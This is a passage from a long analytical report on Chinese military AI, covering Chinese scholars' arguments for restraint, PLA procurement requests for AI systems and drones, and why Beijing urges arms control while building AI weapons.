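There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. A ban on all autonomous weapons would include the guns that protect ships against incoming missiles, which have to fire within seconds, without waiting for an officer. China also argues that widening the discussion makes states less likely to agree, because so much of the technology has civilian uses. *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes researchers who think the definition sets an "extremely high threshold". But Chinese delegates told the researchers that it wasn't narrow, because technology might soon make weapons with no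 human oversight a reality, especially in the United States.

European governments have proposed something similar. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, Finland, France, Germany and four other countries wanted to outlaw lethal weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and to regulate the rest. An officer who orders a launch arguably keeps the weapon within a chain of command, so the European ban would be fairly narrow too. But it would cover some weapons that the Chinese ban would not, because a weapon wouldn't have to learn or kill indiscriminately to be banned.

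### War by accident

The scholars' most common argument is about speed. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University ties the risk to the level of war. Qi thinks that AI in single weapons has fairly limited effects, though they can spread. The risk grows when software combines intelligence from every service and recommends strikes across a whole theatre. Each side then reacts faster to the other, and a local incident could become a major battle before anyone can contain it. Qi fears that events could move too fast for commanders, or that the speed could "seduce" them into escalating.

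Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beyond the AI Race* that a rival may be unable to tell whether an AI system has malfunctioned or attacked. If a software failure made a Chinese drone fly at an American destroyer, the captain couldn't inspect the drone's software. If his own defences also reacted automatically, he would have almost no time to ask the Chinese side what had happened.

Ding and Jiang, the two Shanghai scholars who worry about American AI and the nuclear balance, explain that keeping a person in charge may not help because people trust machines too much. They cite research showing that people mind betrayal by a machine less than betrayal by a human, accept a machine's output without checking it, and assume that the safety checks on an old system still work on its replacement. An officer can therefore have the formal power to refuse but hardly ever use it.

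The strongest objection to this argument for restraint is that it can equally support more automation. Chen Hanghui, the PLA academic who wrote in 2016 that AI would change the rules of war, predicted that combat would eventually move too fast for human minds to follow. If he is right, an army that insists on human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. In 2018 Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning wrote in PLA Daily that the spread of AI through command, equipment and tactics was inevitable. Although Ding and Jiang worry about accidents, they cite that article with approval when they advise the PLA to adapt.

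AI can also give leaders more time. If software analyzes a warning in one minute instead of ten, leaders have nine more minutes to think, as long as they use them that way. Fast analysis is much less dangerous than fast retaliation. The fear of accidents is therefore a good reason to forbid machines to return fire without permission in some places, such as around nuclear forces or between ships at sea, but a poor reason to limit military AI in general.

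### China's nuclear deterrent

Many Chinese writers fear that American AI will find China's nuclear missiles. Qi adds that the weaker side, expecting a strike, might fire its missiles before it lost them. He also notes that AI is entering nuclear systems at many points, including intelligence, warning and communications, so a rule about who decides to launch covers only one of them. The 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, for instance, doesn't stop China or the United States from using AI to search for the other's launchers.

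Ding and Jiang suggest rules that would go further. China and the United States could promise not to try to deceive the AI in each other's nuclear systems, for example by feeding it false data. They could test relevant weapons strictly and notify each other before sensitive operations. Ding and Jiang also think China could urge all nuclear states to give up launch on warning. This advice is awkward for Beijing, which the Pentagon suspects of wanting to be able to launch on warning itself. In its 2025 white paper, the Chinese government listed early warning and rapid response among the nuclear capabilities it is improving.

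This premise mainly gives the United States, rather than China, a reason for restraint. A country whose missiles are becoming easier to find will want to hide them better, build more of them and attack the sensors that look for them. Ding and Jiang describe China doing much of this, and list work on more mobile missiles, electronic warfare, lasers and hunting submarines as Chinese responses to American pressure. The list includes research into a radar that detects the tiny ripples a submarine's noise makes on the sea surface. If that radar ever worked in the open ocean, American submarines would become easier to find, as China's launchers are becoming now.

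So the threat to China's deterrent can justify a bargain in which both countries limit the search for each other's nuclear forces, but not China holding back alone. Ding and Jiang understand this, and say China needs stronger AI forces as well as rules.

### Machines that fail

Qi also worries that current AI systems can lead people into serious mistakes because they are opaque and may have learned from bad data. Ding and Jiang think the danger is greatest in nuclear decisions. Since no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, software has very little data to learn from. It may misread an attack on a base that holds both conventional and nuclear weapons, and an enemy can forge radar signals or jam communications. If American developers assume that China is hostile, Ding and Jiang expect the developers' software to recommend aggression more often.

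Even an accurate warning system can mislead. Suppose that it detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on only one day in a thousand. If a real attack comes once in a hundred years on average, only about one alarm in 38 is real, and an officer who approves whatever the system recommends would nearly always be wrong. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack might be 1 percent a day, about ten alarms in eleven would be real. But nobody can measure the system's false-alarm rate in a crisis, because there have been too few crises to test it on.

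Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in the Chinese magazine *Military Digest* against reform based on a vague idea of AI. They thought that AI might bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", in Zeng's translation. Their concern that AI would make the PLA worse at fighting is probably more persuasive to officers than any ethical argument.

Hu Xiaofeng, the PLA author who warned that latecomers to military AI might never catch up, accepted that the army shouldn't rush. "We can't be eager for quick success, but we can't sit still," he wrote. He saw the technology's unreliability as a reason to work harder on it. One can add that human officers also misread warnings, and that armies already have good reasons to avoid equipment that doesn't work.

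Hu's reply is convincing about research but less so about deployment. An army can study a technology for years without trusting it in battle, and fielding it too early harms that army more than anyone else. This harm to itself is the only premise that gives China a reason to hold back even if the United States doesn't. It is also the premise closest to official policy, since the foreign ministry warned against premature use in its 2021 paper. But officers who expect a war soon will disagree with those who don't about what counts as premature.

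### The race that nobody wins

Finally, Qi argues that China and the United States could "win the race but lose security". He thinks their rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma because each country hopes to use AI to change the balance in its favour, not merely to preserve what it has.

That difference matters a great deal for restraint. The table ranks four outcomes for one country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), first if the country wants only safety and then if it also wants an advantage.

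| Outcome | Wants only safety | Wants an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races and the rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 1 | 1 |

A country that wants only safety will hold back if it is confident that its rival will too, so reassurance may be enough. A country that wants an advantage does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Two such countries will both race, although both would prefer that neither did. They need an agreement with some way of detecting cheating, which is hard because software is difficult to inspect and, as Ding and Jiang add, the same drone can scout or attack. If Qi is right about motives, his remedies of dialogue and communication will reduce accidents but won't stop the race.

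Xiao puts more of the blame on the way people talk about AI. She thinks describing it as a race makes speed the priority, discourages governments from sharing safety information and leads each to treat the other's precautions as hostile. She wants governments to manage risks separately from competing over capabilities. This is sensible for things such as agreeing on terms or running joint exercises, but harder for weapons, because an army that explains how its system fails also tells its rival how to defeat it.

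Hu's argument about never catching up is strongest here. If the rankings in the first column are treated as amounts, a country that wants only safety should hold back if it thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to race. If falling behind is a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1, the country should hold back only if that likelihood is below 10%. No Chinese planner who reads the Pentagon's plans for an "AI-first" force could put it that low. In 2017 Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, also warned against falling behind: "Being backward means being under the control of others."

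It is unclear how likely the disaster is. Hu was writing soon after AlphaGo's victory, when many people in China thought AI might suddenly transform command. If leads in military AI turn out to be short-lived, the case for restraint is stronger.

### How far they agree, and who listens

The scholars who favour restraint agree that humans must control nuclear weapons, that Beijing and Washington should talk, and that the UN should help write the rules. None proposes that China stop building military AI or accept limits that the United States doesn't accept. They disagree about who is at fault. Ding and Jiang mostly blame the United States. Qi describes two countries with similar ambitions, and Xiao thinks both have been misled by the idea of a race.

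The two papers also give different reasons for wanting rules. Ding and Jiang advise China to lead the writing of global rules partly to constrain American efforts to gain absolute military superiority. They also call "intelligence power" a possible successor to land power and sea power, and hope the PLA can use it to overtake the United States. They treat restraint in use and a faster build-up as parts of one policy. Qi gives more weight to the danger both countries share, but he too expects neither to make concessions on its own.

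These writers are a minority. Few of the 140 articles that Zeng studied urged caution, and the most cited and downloaded of the 140 was by Hu and two colleagues, on AlphaGo's military uses. Some scholars who favour restraint also write for foreigners. Qi's 2026 essay appeared on the Hong Kong-based site China-US Focus, and Xiao's is in English, so both are partly addressed to Americans. Ding and Jiang published in Chinese in a journal that Chinese specialists read, so their advice is better evidence of the domestic debate.

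There is very little evidence that any of these arguments has changed Chinese policy. Qi claims that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts have had "tangible policy impact", but he gives no example and complains that bureaucratic barriers keep the ideas out of military decisions. The government's influence on the arguments is easier to see. When Ding and Jiang recommend graded regulation and caution about immature technology, they quote the government's 2021 paper, and their article came out of a project in Shanghai's official social-science research programme.

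Qi's comparison of the two countries has a similar gap, because he doesn't name a Chinese regulation that limits what the PLA may build or field. As an example of American restraint, he cites a Pentagon directive that requires human judgement over the use of force and senior review before the military develops or fields certain autonomous weapons. His Chinese examples are the government's proposals to other states.

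American behaviour may influence the Chinese debate more than Chinese scholars do. Zeng found that the 140 articles mentioned the United States more often than all other countries combined, usually as a model or a threat. Zeng therefore thinks that careful American rules could make the PLA more careful. If so, Hegseth's order to accept the risks of imperfect AI to gain speed will have helped the Chinese authors who want China to move faster.

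## What the Chinese military is building with AI

The PLA publishes many of its purchase requests online, and they are the best public evidence of what it wants from AI. Unlike a journal article, a request shows that someone in the PLA had a budget for the item, though not that a supplier delivered anything that worked. CSET has collected thousands of these documents, so much of what outsiders know about the subject comes from a handful of staff at one research centre.

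### The requests

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. These documents describe what the PLA wants and invite companies to bid. The researchers used keyword searches and an OpenAI language model to pick the AI-related requests out of a larger set, and used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset and checked the translations they relied on against the Chinese.

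The researchers counted any request that may involve AI, including those for data collection and chips, so some of the 9,000 requests probably have little to do with AI. But the sample contains no classified documents, and the researchers found no request for a major weapon in it. They also left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. They didn't count requests by category, because many fit several. The documents are no longer online and the paper doesn't cite them individually, so other scholars can't easily check its findings.

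| Area | Examples of what PLA units asked for |
|---|---|
| Decision support | Forecasts of unrest and political tension from news and social media |
| Finding targets | Software that sees through camouflage or identifies ships, submarines and satellites |
| Watching the sea and space | Maps of ocean noise and ship traffic, predictions of satellite orbits |
| Surveillance | Recognition of faces and ways of walking, recovery of deleted phone data |
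| Psychological operations | Tools to make and detect deepfakes, maps of online communities |
| Communications and cyber | Jamming of satellite signals, networks for drone swarms, detection of intruders |

One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. That range would cover the Taiwan Strait and all of Taiwan from the Chinese coast. The researchers treat the system as a tool for coordinating autonomous systems, though it is unclear from the request alone how much each aircraft would decide for itself.

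Another unit wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library of samples. Users could then replace people's faces or heads in a video and generate artificial scenes with sound. A separate request was for deepfake detectors, with four detection models and three sets of test data.

A third request is for a "global underwater marine environment dynamic analysis system" that uses satellite measurements of the height and temperature of the sea surface. Sound bends as it passes through water of varying temperature and salinity, so a navy that listens for submarines has to know these conditions. The same data would help fishermen and weather forecasters. But the PLA also asked for software that identifies underwater objects from sonar, and American submarines would be among the greatest dangers to a Chinese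 fleet off Taiwan.

A fourth buyer wanted software for inspecting phones that could recover data from deleted apps and search WeChat and Alipay payment records for signs of gambling. The researchers can't tell whether the phones would belong to soldiers or civilians. Soldiers seem more likely, since gambling debts make them easy to blackmail. If so, the military wants to use some of its AI to monitor its own personnel.

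Many requests give the supplier only three to six months, and most have small budgets. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is running quick experiments and expects some to fail. That is plausible, but three months is also about long enough to adapt software a company already sells, so some requests may be for ordinary purchases. Many requests also require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the newest companies.

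The researchers also warn about the word *mubiao*. It means "target", but engineers use it for any object a sensor detects. A request for "space target detection" could come from someone who wants to destroy satellites or someone who wants to avoid hitting them.

### The suppliers

Award notices are better evidence than requests because they show that the PLA chose a supplier. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years. It found that 1,560 organisations won at least one contract, and it looked closely at the 338 that won two or more.

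Of these, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned companies or the research institutes. State-owned companies earned more, $243 million against $101 million, because their average contract was worth over four times as much. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), the state company that flew the early drone swarms, won 90 contracts, the most of any state-owned company. Among companies that reported no state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for translating speech and one for a decision-support system. McFaul and colleagues relied on companies' own reports, and they expect many of the firms that reported no state ownership to have undeclared ties to the state.

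The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of only about $256,000 each. CSET estimated several years ago that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. The public notices come to about a sixth of that, so most of the spending probably doesn't appear in them.

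The number of notices rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the CSET paper gives the increase as 16 percent. The value of the notices rose 12.5 percent, somewhat faster than China's defence budget. Two part-years of incomplete data are too little to establish a trend.

### DeepSeek in uniform

Anyone can download DeepSeek's open models, so a PLA unit can have a contractor build a system around one without asking the company. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several PLA requests for such systems. In August 2025 a unit asked for a DeepSeek model to translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in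 Anhui province asked for a cyber training range that could connect to DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack", and another request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

McFaul and Bresnick were arguing for limits on chip exports and presumably chose striking examples. Other researchers have found similar requests, but not many. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens that named DeepSeek over six months in 2025, on a website that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters found a dozen and couldn't verify all of Jamestown's. Private companies won most of the contracts Jamestown found. One of the biggest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a computer maker that mainly uses Huawei chips.

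### Autonomous weapons since 2021

*Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's earlier study of PLA contracts, published in 2021, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020. According to Bresnick's later summary of CSET's work, the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, logistics and maintenance, and navigation and target recognition. Target recognition is a component of autonomous weapons, but weapons that choose and attack targets on their own hardly appeared in the study.

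The counts of 343 and 2,857 contracts are not directly comparable, because the newer study covers two years, uses a wider definition and had a language model help with the search. The change in what the PLA asks for is more informative. The 2020 records predate ChatGPT by two years, and the PLA now wants language models for planning, hacking and commanding drones. CSET researchers also write in *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) that the PLA is developing swarms that can identify, track and jointly attack an enemy, and is asking for large quantities of small, cheap drones. The Diplomat's *Machines in the Alleyways* describes PLA-linked research on lethal swarms for fighting in cities, possibly in Taiwan, that would need little human oversight.

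There is now much more evidence that the PLA is interested in autonomous weapons than there was in 2021. There is still no public contract for a weapon plainly meant to kill without a person's approval, but this is weak evidence that the PLA isn't developing one, because it would almost certainly classify such a contract.

### Displayed, tested and in service

The parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025 included uncrewed ground vehicles, underwater drones and several models of wingman drones, which fly beside crewed fighters. The table adds systems that Chinese media have shown before or since.

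| System | What the public has seen | Evidence of service |
|---|---|---|
| Wingman drones | Displayed at the parade; pilots practise with simulated ones | None |
| GJ-11 stealth attack drone | Filmed flying with J-20 and J-16 fighters | Unclear |
| Underwater drones | Displayed at the parade | None for the new models |
| Robot "wolves" on four legs | Tested with drones in an urban exercise, August 2025 | Unclear |
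| Jiu Tian, which carries 100 to 150 small drones | Reportedly flight-tested, June 2025 | None |
| Atlas, a swarm launched from trucks | Demonstrated on state television, March 2026 | Unclear |
| Small army drones | Filmed scouting and striking an uncrewed boat, August 2026 | Yes, but how autonomous they are is unknown |

The army drones are the least glamorous item in the table, but they have the best evidence. China Military Online's *When Drones Swoop* (2026) is a short official video of them at work, and nothing in its caption suggests that they choose their own targets. The wingmen are further from service than they appeared at the parade. Indian Defense News' *AI-Powered Loyal Wingmen Join Chinese Fighter Pilot Training* (2026) relays a report from PLA media that an aviation brigade in southern China trains younger pilots with them, but only in a simulator on the ground. This still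 lets pilots learn to manage drones before the real ones arrive. Another brigade, equipped with J-20s, had begun trying out tactics for crewed and uncrewed aircraft by 2024.

American analysts disagree about how far along the PLA is. *China Readies Drone Swarms for Future War* (2025), published by CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, judges that in the summer of 2025 the PLA tested and "apparently fielded" some of the most advanced uncrewed systems in the world. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which belongs to the US Air Force, called the PLA's adoption of swarms and wingmen uneven and in places unverified. According to FlightGlobal, the institute attributes the slow use of wingmen to immature technology, little integration into units and a lack of clear doctrine. The institute's caution fits the public record better, since a flight test does not show that a unit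 has the training and spare parts to operate the aircraft.

### How a swarm divides its work

A drone swarm has to search an area, assign tasks to its aircraft, attack, and check the damage. Some aircraft may carry cameras, others jammers or explosives, and a few may only relay messages or draw fire.

The PLA hasn't published how its swarms assign tasks, but a common method in the open literature is an auction. Suppose drone A is 4 km from a radar and 6 km from a truck, while drone B is 5 km from the radar and 12 km from the truck. If the nearest drone took the radar, A would fly 4 km and B 12 km, a total of 16 km. In an auction, each drone bases its bid for the radar on how much farther it would have to fly to the truck. That is 7 km for B and only 2 km for A, so B wins the radar, A takes the truck, and they fly a total of 11 km. The drones calculate all this themselves, and if the enemy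 shoots B down, the others hold a new auction.

The operator draws the search area, chooses which kinds of target count, sets the conditions for attack and can call the swarm back. The operator may also have to approve each strike, which is reasonable with five drones. But if 80 drones each report one possible target in the same ten minutes, a single operator has seven and a half seconds per target. In practice the operator would approve targets in groups, or set the rules beforehand and watch.

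If jamming cuts a swarm's link to its operator, the swarm can fly home, keep searching without attacking, or attack under its earlier orders. A swarm that attacks in this way is an autonomous weapon, but if it strikes only certain kinds of target, it would still fall outside the ban China has proposed. Chinese sources rarely discuss which of the three a PLA swarm would do.

CETC, which sells drone swarms, admits that large formations are a poor guide to capability. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that the company judges swarms partly by whether they survive, understand their surroundings and plan well. CETC also claims that China is moving from small demonstrations to large-scale use, a claim that helps its sales.

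### Attacking the links

The PLA's main theory of war is probably what the Pentagon calls system destruction warfare. A modern force depends on connections, such as when a satellite detects a ship, a data link carries the position to a headquarters, an officer picks a weapon, and a launcher fires it. The PLA aims to break those connections so that the enemy can't use its ships and aircraft together, even if most of them survive.

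If an attack depends on five links that each work 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works 59 percent of the time. If an enemy cuts the reliability of just one link to 20 percent, the chain works 13 percent of the time. But if there is a second, independent chain that is as reliable as the first one was and that the enemy hasn't found, the chance that at least one of them works is 64 percent, slightly better than the first chain's chance before it was damaged. The enemy's success therefore depends on knowing which links matter and where the backups are.

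The Pentagon describes a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find the weak points of an enemy's system and strike them. This concept would explain many of the PLA's requests for AI, including those for orbit-tracking algorithms, tools that pick out enemy radio signals and software that combines data from different sensors. It would also explain the requests for deepfakes, because PLA theorists count the minds of enemy leaders and citizens as part of the battlefield. Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the PLA's National Defence University, defines intelligentized war as a single war fought on land, at sea, in the air, in space, across networks and in people's thinking, according to Toyo Keizai's *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態*.

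The doctrine applies equally to the PLA, because an army that runs on sensors, networks and software has more links for an opponent to cut. In the articles Bresnick read, Chinese experts told their colleagues that they doubted whether the PLA could protect its networks or keep communicating in an intense war.

### Commanders who have never fought

Hardly any serving Chinese officer has been in a war. The PLA calls the resulting complacency "peace disease", and Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) titled their report on whether the PLA is ready for battle *Peace Disease*. Since the mid-2010s, PLA newspapers have also criticised the "five incapables", meaning officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy troops or cope with surprises.

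Decision-support software looks like a remedy because it can do roughly what an experienced staff does. It can combine reports into one picture, suggest a few courses of action and estimate how each would turn out. Probasco and colleagues think this is why the PLA wants such systems more than other armies do. The software would also let a distant headquarters see what a junior officer sees and overrule him, which appeals to a Party that insists on controlling the military.

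Using software to make up for officers' inexperience is risky because inexperienced officers are the least able to notice a bad recommendation. *China's AI Arsenal* warns that the PLA may substitute software for good officers and misread military or diplomatic signals as a result. Some of the systems the PLA has requested would draw on news and social media, which an enemy can flood with false reports.

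Some Chinese officers instead want to give people at the front more authority. PLA Daily writers argued in November 2026 that drone warfare moves too fast for China's chain of command, and pointed to Delta, the Ukrainian system that shares a picture of the battlefield with front-line units. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that American analysts doubt the Party will allow front-line units more authority.

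In a 2025 PLA study, Colonel Zhao Hui and Major Zhang Yicheng expect uncrewed systems to become a main form of combat and want the Party's political work to keep control of them. Gertz's *China shifting military forces to advanced drone warfare(Ⅱ)* quotes an analyst who thinks that compulsory political and ethical reviews could make the PLA slower than American forces. Gertz presents drone strikes on enemy generals as a Chinese plan, but the passage he quotes from the study describes them as something China's adversaries are likely to do.

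### What stands in the way

Chinese experts complain first about data. Software needs many examples to recognise an American destroyer from any angle, in bad weather and under jamming, and the radar and electronic signatures of foreign weapons aren't available on the internet. The experts in Bresnick's articles also criticised the PLA's high-end sensors and how it collects and manages data. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported in November 2026 that Chinese researchers still regard the shortage of realistic data as an obstacle for uncrewed systems. The Syrian news agency SANA added in its summary of the report that Russian experience with drones in Ukraine might fill part of the gap.

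The experts also thought that the PLA's technical standards and its procedures for evaluating AI were inadequate. Some PLA studies of DeepSeek use small samples, which is a serious weakness. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a system that passes 20 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 14 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 percent takes about 300 tests without a failure, under conditions that resemble war.

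Chips limit how much the PLA can train and run. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which American law barred it from buying, to use with models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Sixteen chips are enough only to run or adapt existing models. McFaul and Bresnick have found hundreds of requests for American-designed hardware since 2023. These show that parts of the PLA want American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military can't rely on them and doesn't need them. Other requests require Chinese hardware. According to SANA, the commission found that China still can't match the most advanced foreign processors, memory chips and chipmaking machines. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced rules against renting such chips remotely through data centres in third countries.

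The PLA's doubts about AI's reliability may last longer than its shortage of chips. Many of the writers Bresnick read worried about using unreliable AI in war. They expected it to fight badly and feared it would attack Chinese troops, kill civilians, or start or escalate a war. More recent PLA research identifies specific faults in DeepSeek's models. Researchers at the army's artillery and air defence academy found the R1 model too big for small drones, while the more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Others worried about delays when the network is under strain and about decisions that nobody can explain afterwards. Most of these writers still want the PLA to adopt DeepSeek, with more testing and people in control.

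Xi's purges have reached the people who buy the military's weapons. Li Shangfu, who ran the PLA's equipment department before he became defence minister, was removed as minister in 2023 and expelled from the Party in 2024 for corruption. Smaller frauds continue. The military barred Shanxi 100 Trust, which won the big DeepSeek contract, from bidding for a year because it had submitted falsified documents.

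There is little sign that the purges have slowed the PLA's build-up. The Pentagon's annual report of December 2025 called it "historic" (Noury, 2025, *China’s military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). In 2026 the congressional commission also saw steady progress, along with the greatest concentration of military power in one man since Mao (Gertz, *China speeding up U.S. subversion, global expansion, report warns(Ⅰ)*). Ships and missiles already in production can still be built after a few generals are removed. Experimental software depends more on officers who will report bad test results, and an officer who has watched his superiors disappear has good reason to keep quiet.

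## Why China urges restraint and builds AI weapons at the same time

In their arms control white paper of November 2025, Chinese officials promised to stay out of any AI arms race and defended the military use of AI in the same sentence. Analysts explain this double policy in five ways. China may be urging restraint to slow a stronger rival. It may be building weapons to bargain from strength. Its diplomats, officers and scholars may want different things. It may define restraint so narrowly that building AI weapons doesn't violate it. Or its leaders may truly fear military AI but refuse to stop alone.

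All five explanations predict that the PLA will buy AI, so its purchases do little to distinguish between them. More useful evidence comes from how China's wording has changed, which of its proposals would bind China itself, and whom it sends to talks. Two older episodes also help because their outcomes are known. China campaigned against space weapons while testing one of its own, and it signed a ban on nuclear tests.

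### Slowing the stronger side

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) gives the most hostile explanation. Michaela Dodge works at the hawkish National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They think Beijing favours AI arms control because it lags in advanced models and the chips to run them, and because it intends to cheat. They argue that American institutions would enforce a treaty at home, while the Party would prevent its enforcement in China. Their historical examples of cheating are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union, and their evidence about China is mainly its conduct in trade.

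If China urges restraint mainly to hold back stronger rivals, it should demand limits where the United States is strong, avoid them where China is strong, and lose interest as it catches up. Its record on space weapons fits this pattern well. China and Russia had been proposing a treaty against space weapons since 2002. On 11 January 2007 the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a ground-launched missile, leaving more than 3,000 pieces of trackable debris. Thirteen months later China and Russia presented a full draft treaty in Geneva. It would have banned weapons in orbit, which American missile-defence planners had long considered. It would also have banned attacks on satellites, but countries could still have built and tested missiles like the one China had fired. The draft had no provisions for verification, and Washington rejected it.

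In 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles and asked other countries to make the same pledge. China voted against the UN resolution that took up the idea, although it has not destroyed a satellite since 2007.

The AI proposals fit this explanation less well. A government that wanted to slow the Pentagon would ask for a broad ban that covered targeting software and decision support, where American companies are strong. China's definition of an unacceptable weapon leaves these out and would delay almost no American projects. China also asks that no country seek "absolute military advantage", which is closer to what Dodge and Hochberg describe, but it does not name any weapon in that request. Their argument works better for civilian AI, their main subject. They see Premier Li Qiang's July 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization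 as an attempt to let Beijing write the rules.

China's wording did soften early on. In December 2016 its delegation in Geneva supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons "to fill the legal gap", as Lawfare reported. By April 2018, after China had adopted its national AI plan, its position paper only recommended considering how existing law applied. But in November 2026, when China had far better drones than in 2018, it was among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. This is evidence against Dodge and Hochberg, but it is fairly weak because China could expect Russia to block the protocol.

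### Building in order to bargain

NATO gave the clearest example of this strategy in 1979, when it decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe while offering to limit them if Moscow limited its own. A 1987 treaty then eliminated that whole class of missiles on both sides. The strategy could work because NATO said from the start what it was willing to trade. China's papers on military AI don't name any system it would give up in return for an American concession.

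In a more patient version of this explanation, China builds now and negotiates when the terms are better. Tong Zhao's account of the nuclear build-up, in which Xi expects a larger arsenal to make Washington accept China's rise sooner, lends this some support. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, also said China would gladly join nuclear talks as soon as the United States came down to China's level. This version is almost impossible to test for AI, because it predicts that China will offer nothing until some unknown date.

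At first sight, China seems to have bargained from strength over the nuclear test ban. The Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992. China then carried out seven tests between October 1993 and July 1996, six of them during the treaty negotiations in Geneva. Many analysts think it was perfecting smaller warheads for its next generation of missiles. China also held out for a rule that makes inspections harder to start, and the final treaty requires 30 of the 51 members of its governing council to approve an inspection. China signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, the first day it was open for signature.

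However, China gave up more than it got. The United States had tested far more often, so the test ban made its large lead in test data permanent. China's acceptance of the ban is hard to explain if it uses arms control mainly to hold back stronger countries. Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studied the decision, thinks China's concern for its image mattered a great deal. Nearly every country wanted the treaty, and Beijing would have taken much of the blame for wrecking it. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty, but China has kept its testing moratorium for thirty years, unless the disputed American accusation that it broke it in June 2020 is correct.

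The episode suggests that China will accept a limit that puts its military at a disadvantage if its rivals accept it too, if its own engineers have finished what they most needed, and if refusing would leave it isolated. The second condition is harder to apply to military AI, which has no obvious point of completion comparable to a finished warhead.

China is also under much less pressure than it was in 1996. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Red Cross counted 163 states that had called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. But when the Geneva conference met in November, other countries blocked legal rules. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes a draft text that would have had delegates "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both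 phrases, and they were removed. Løvold does not mention China, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. As long as these countries object, China can favour a treaty without having to decide whether to sign one.

### Diplomats, officers and scholars

Perhaps China has no single policy on military AI. The foreign ministry wants a good reputation, the PLA wants weapons, and scholars want to avoid a war. If so, one would expect uncoordinated statements, diplomats surprised by the PLA's actions, and talks without military officers.

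The 2007 anti-satellite test is the best evidence that the PLA acts without consulting China's diplomats. The foreign ministry took twelve days to confirm the test, well after the American press had reported it. Bates Gill and Martin Kleiber argued in *Foreign Affairs* that year that the PLA had probably gone ahead without consulting the diplomats. But the ministry may also have stayed silent because it was waiting for instructions. China's leaders almost certainly approved the programme, even if they gave little thought to how foreigners would react.

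China's calls for restraint on AI have coincided with signs of military interest in it. In 2016, the year Chinese diplomats backed a binding protocol, the retired general Lin Jianchao stressed that AI could be revolutionary for the military, according to Asia Times. The air force's drone-swarm contest was publicised on the day of China's 2018 call for a ban.

Soldiers have also been missing from the AI talks. When China and the United States first held official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, a foreign ministry official led the Chinese side, and Beijing listed only civilian agencies as taking part. In September 2026 the two governments discussed AI again at trade talks in New York between Vice-Premier He Lifeng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gives the subject one sentence and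 names no officer. A vice-premier responsible for trade can't promise anything about the PLA's drones unless the Central Military Commission agrees. But the Americans at those talks were trade officials too, so the absence of soldiers may reflect the format more than a quarrel inside the Chinese government.

The different priorities of the diplomats and the army probably explain some of the bad timing, but they are a poor explanation for a policy that has lasted ten years. Xi has authority over both and could have ended the contradiction at any point. The 2025 white paper presents both halves of the policy side by side, so whoever drafted it knew about both.

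### A promise that forbids very little

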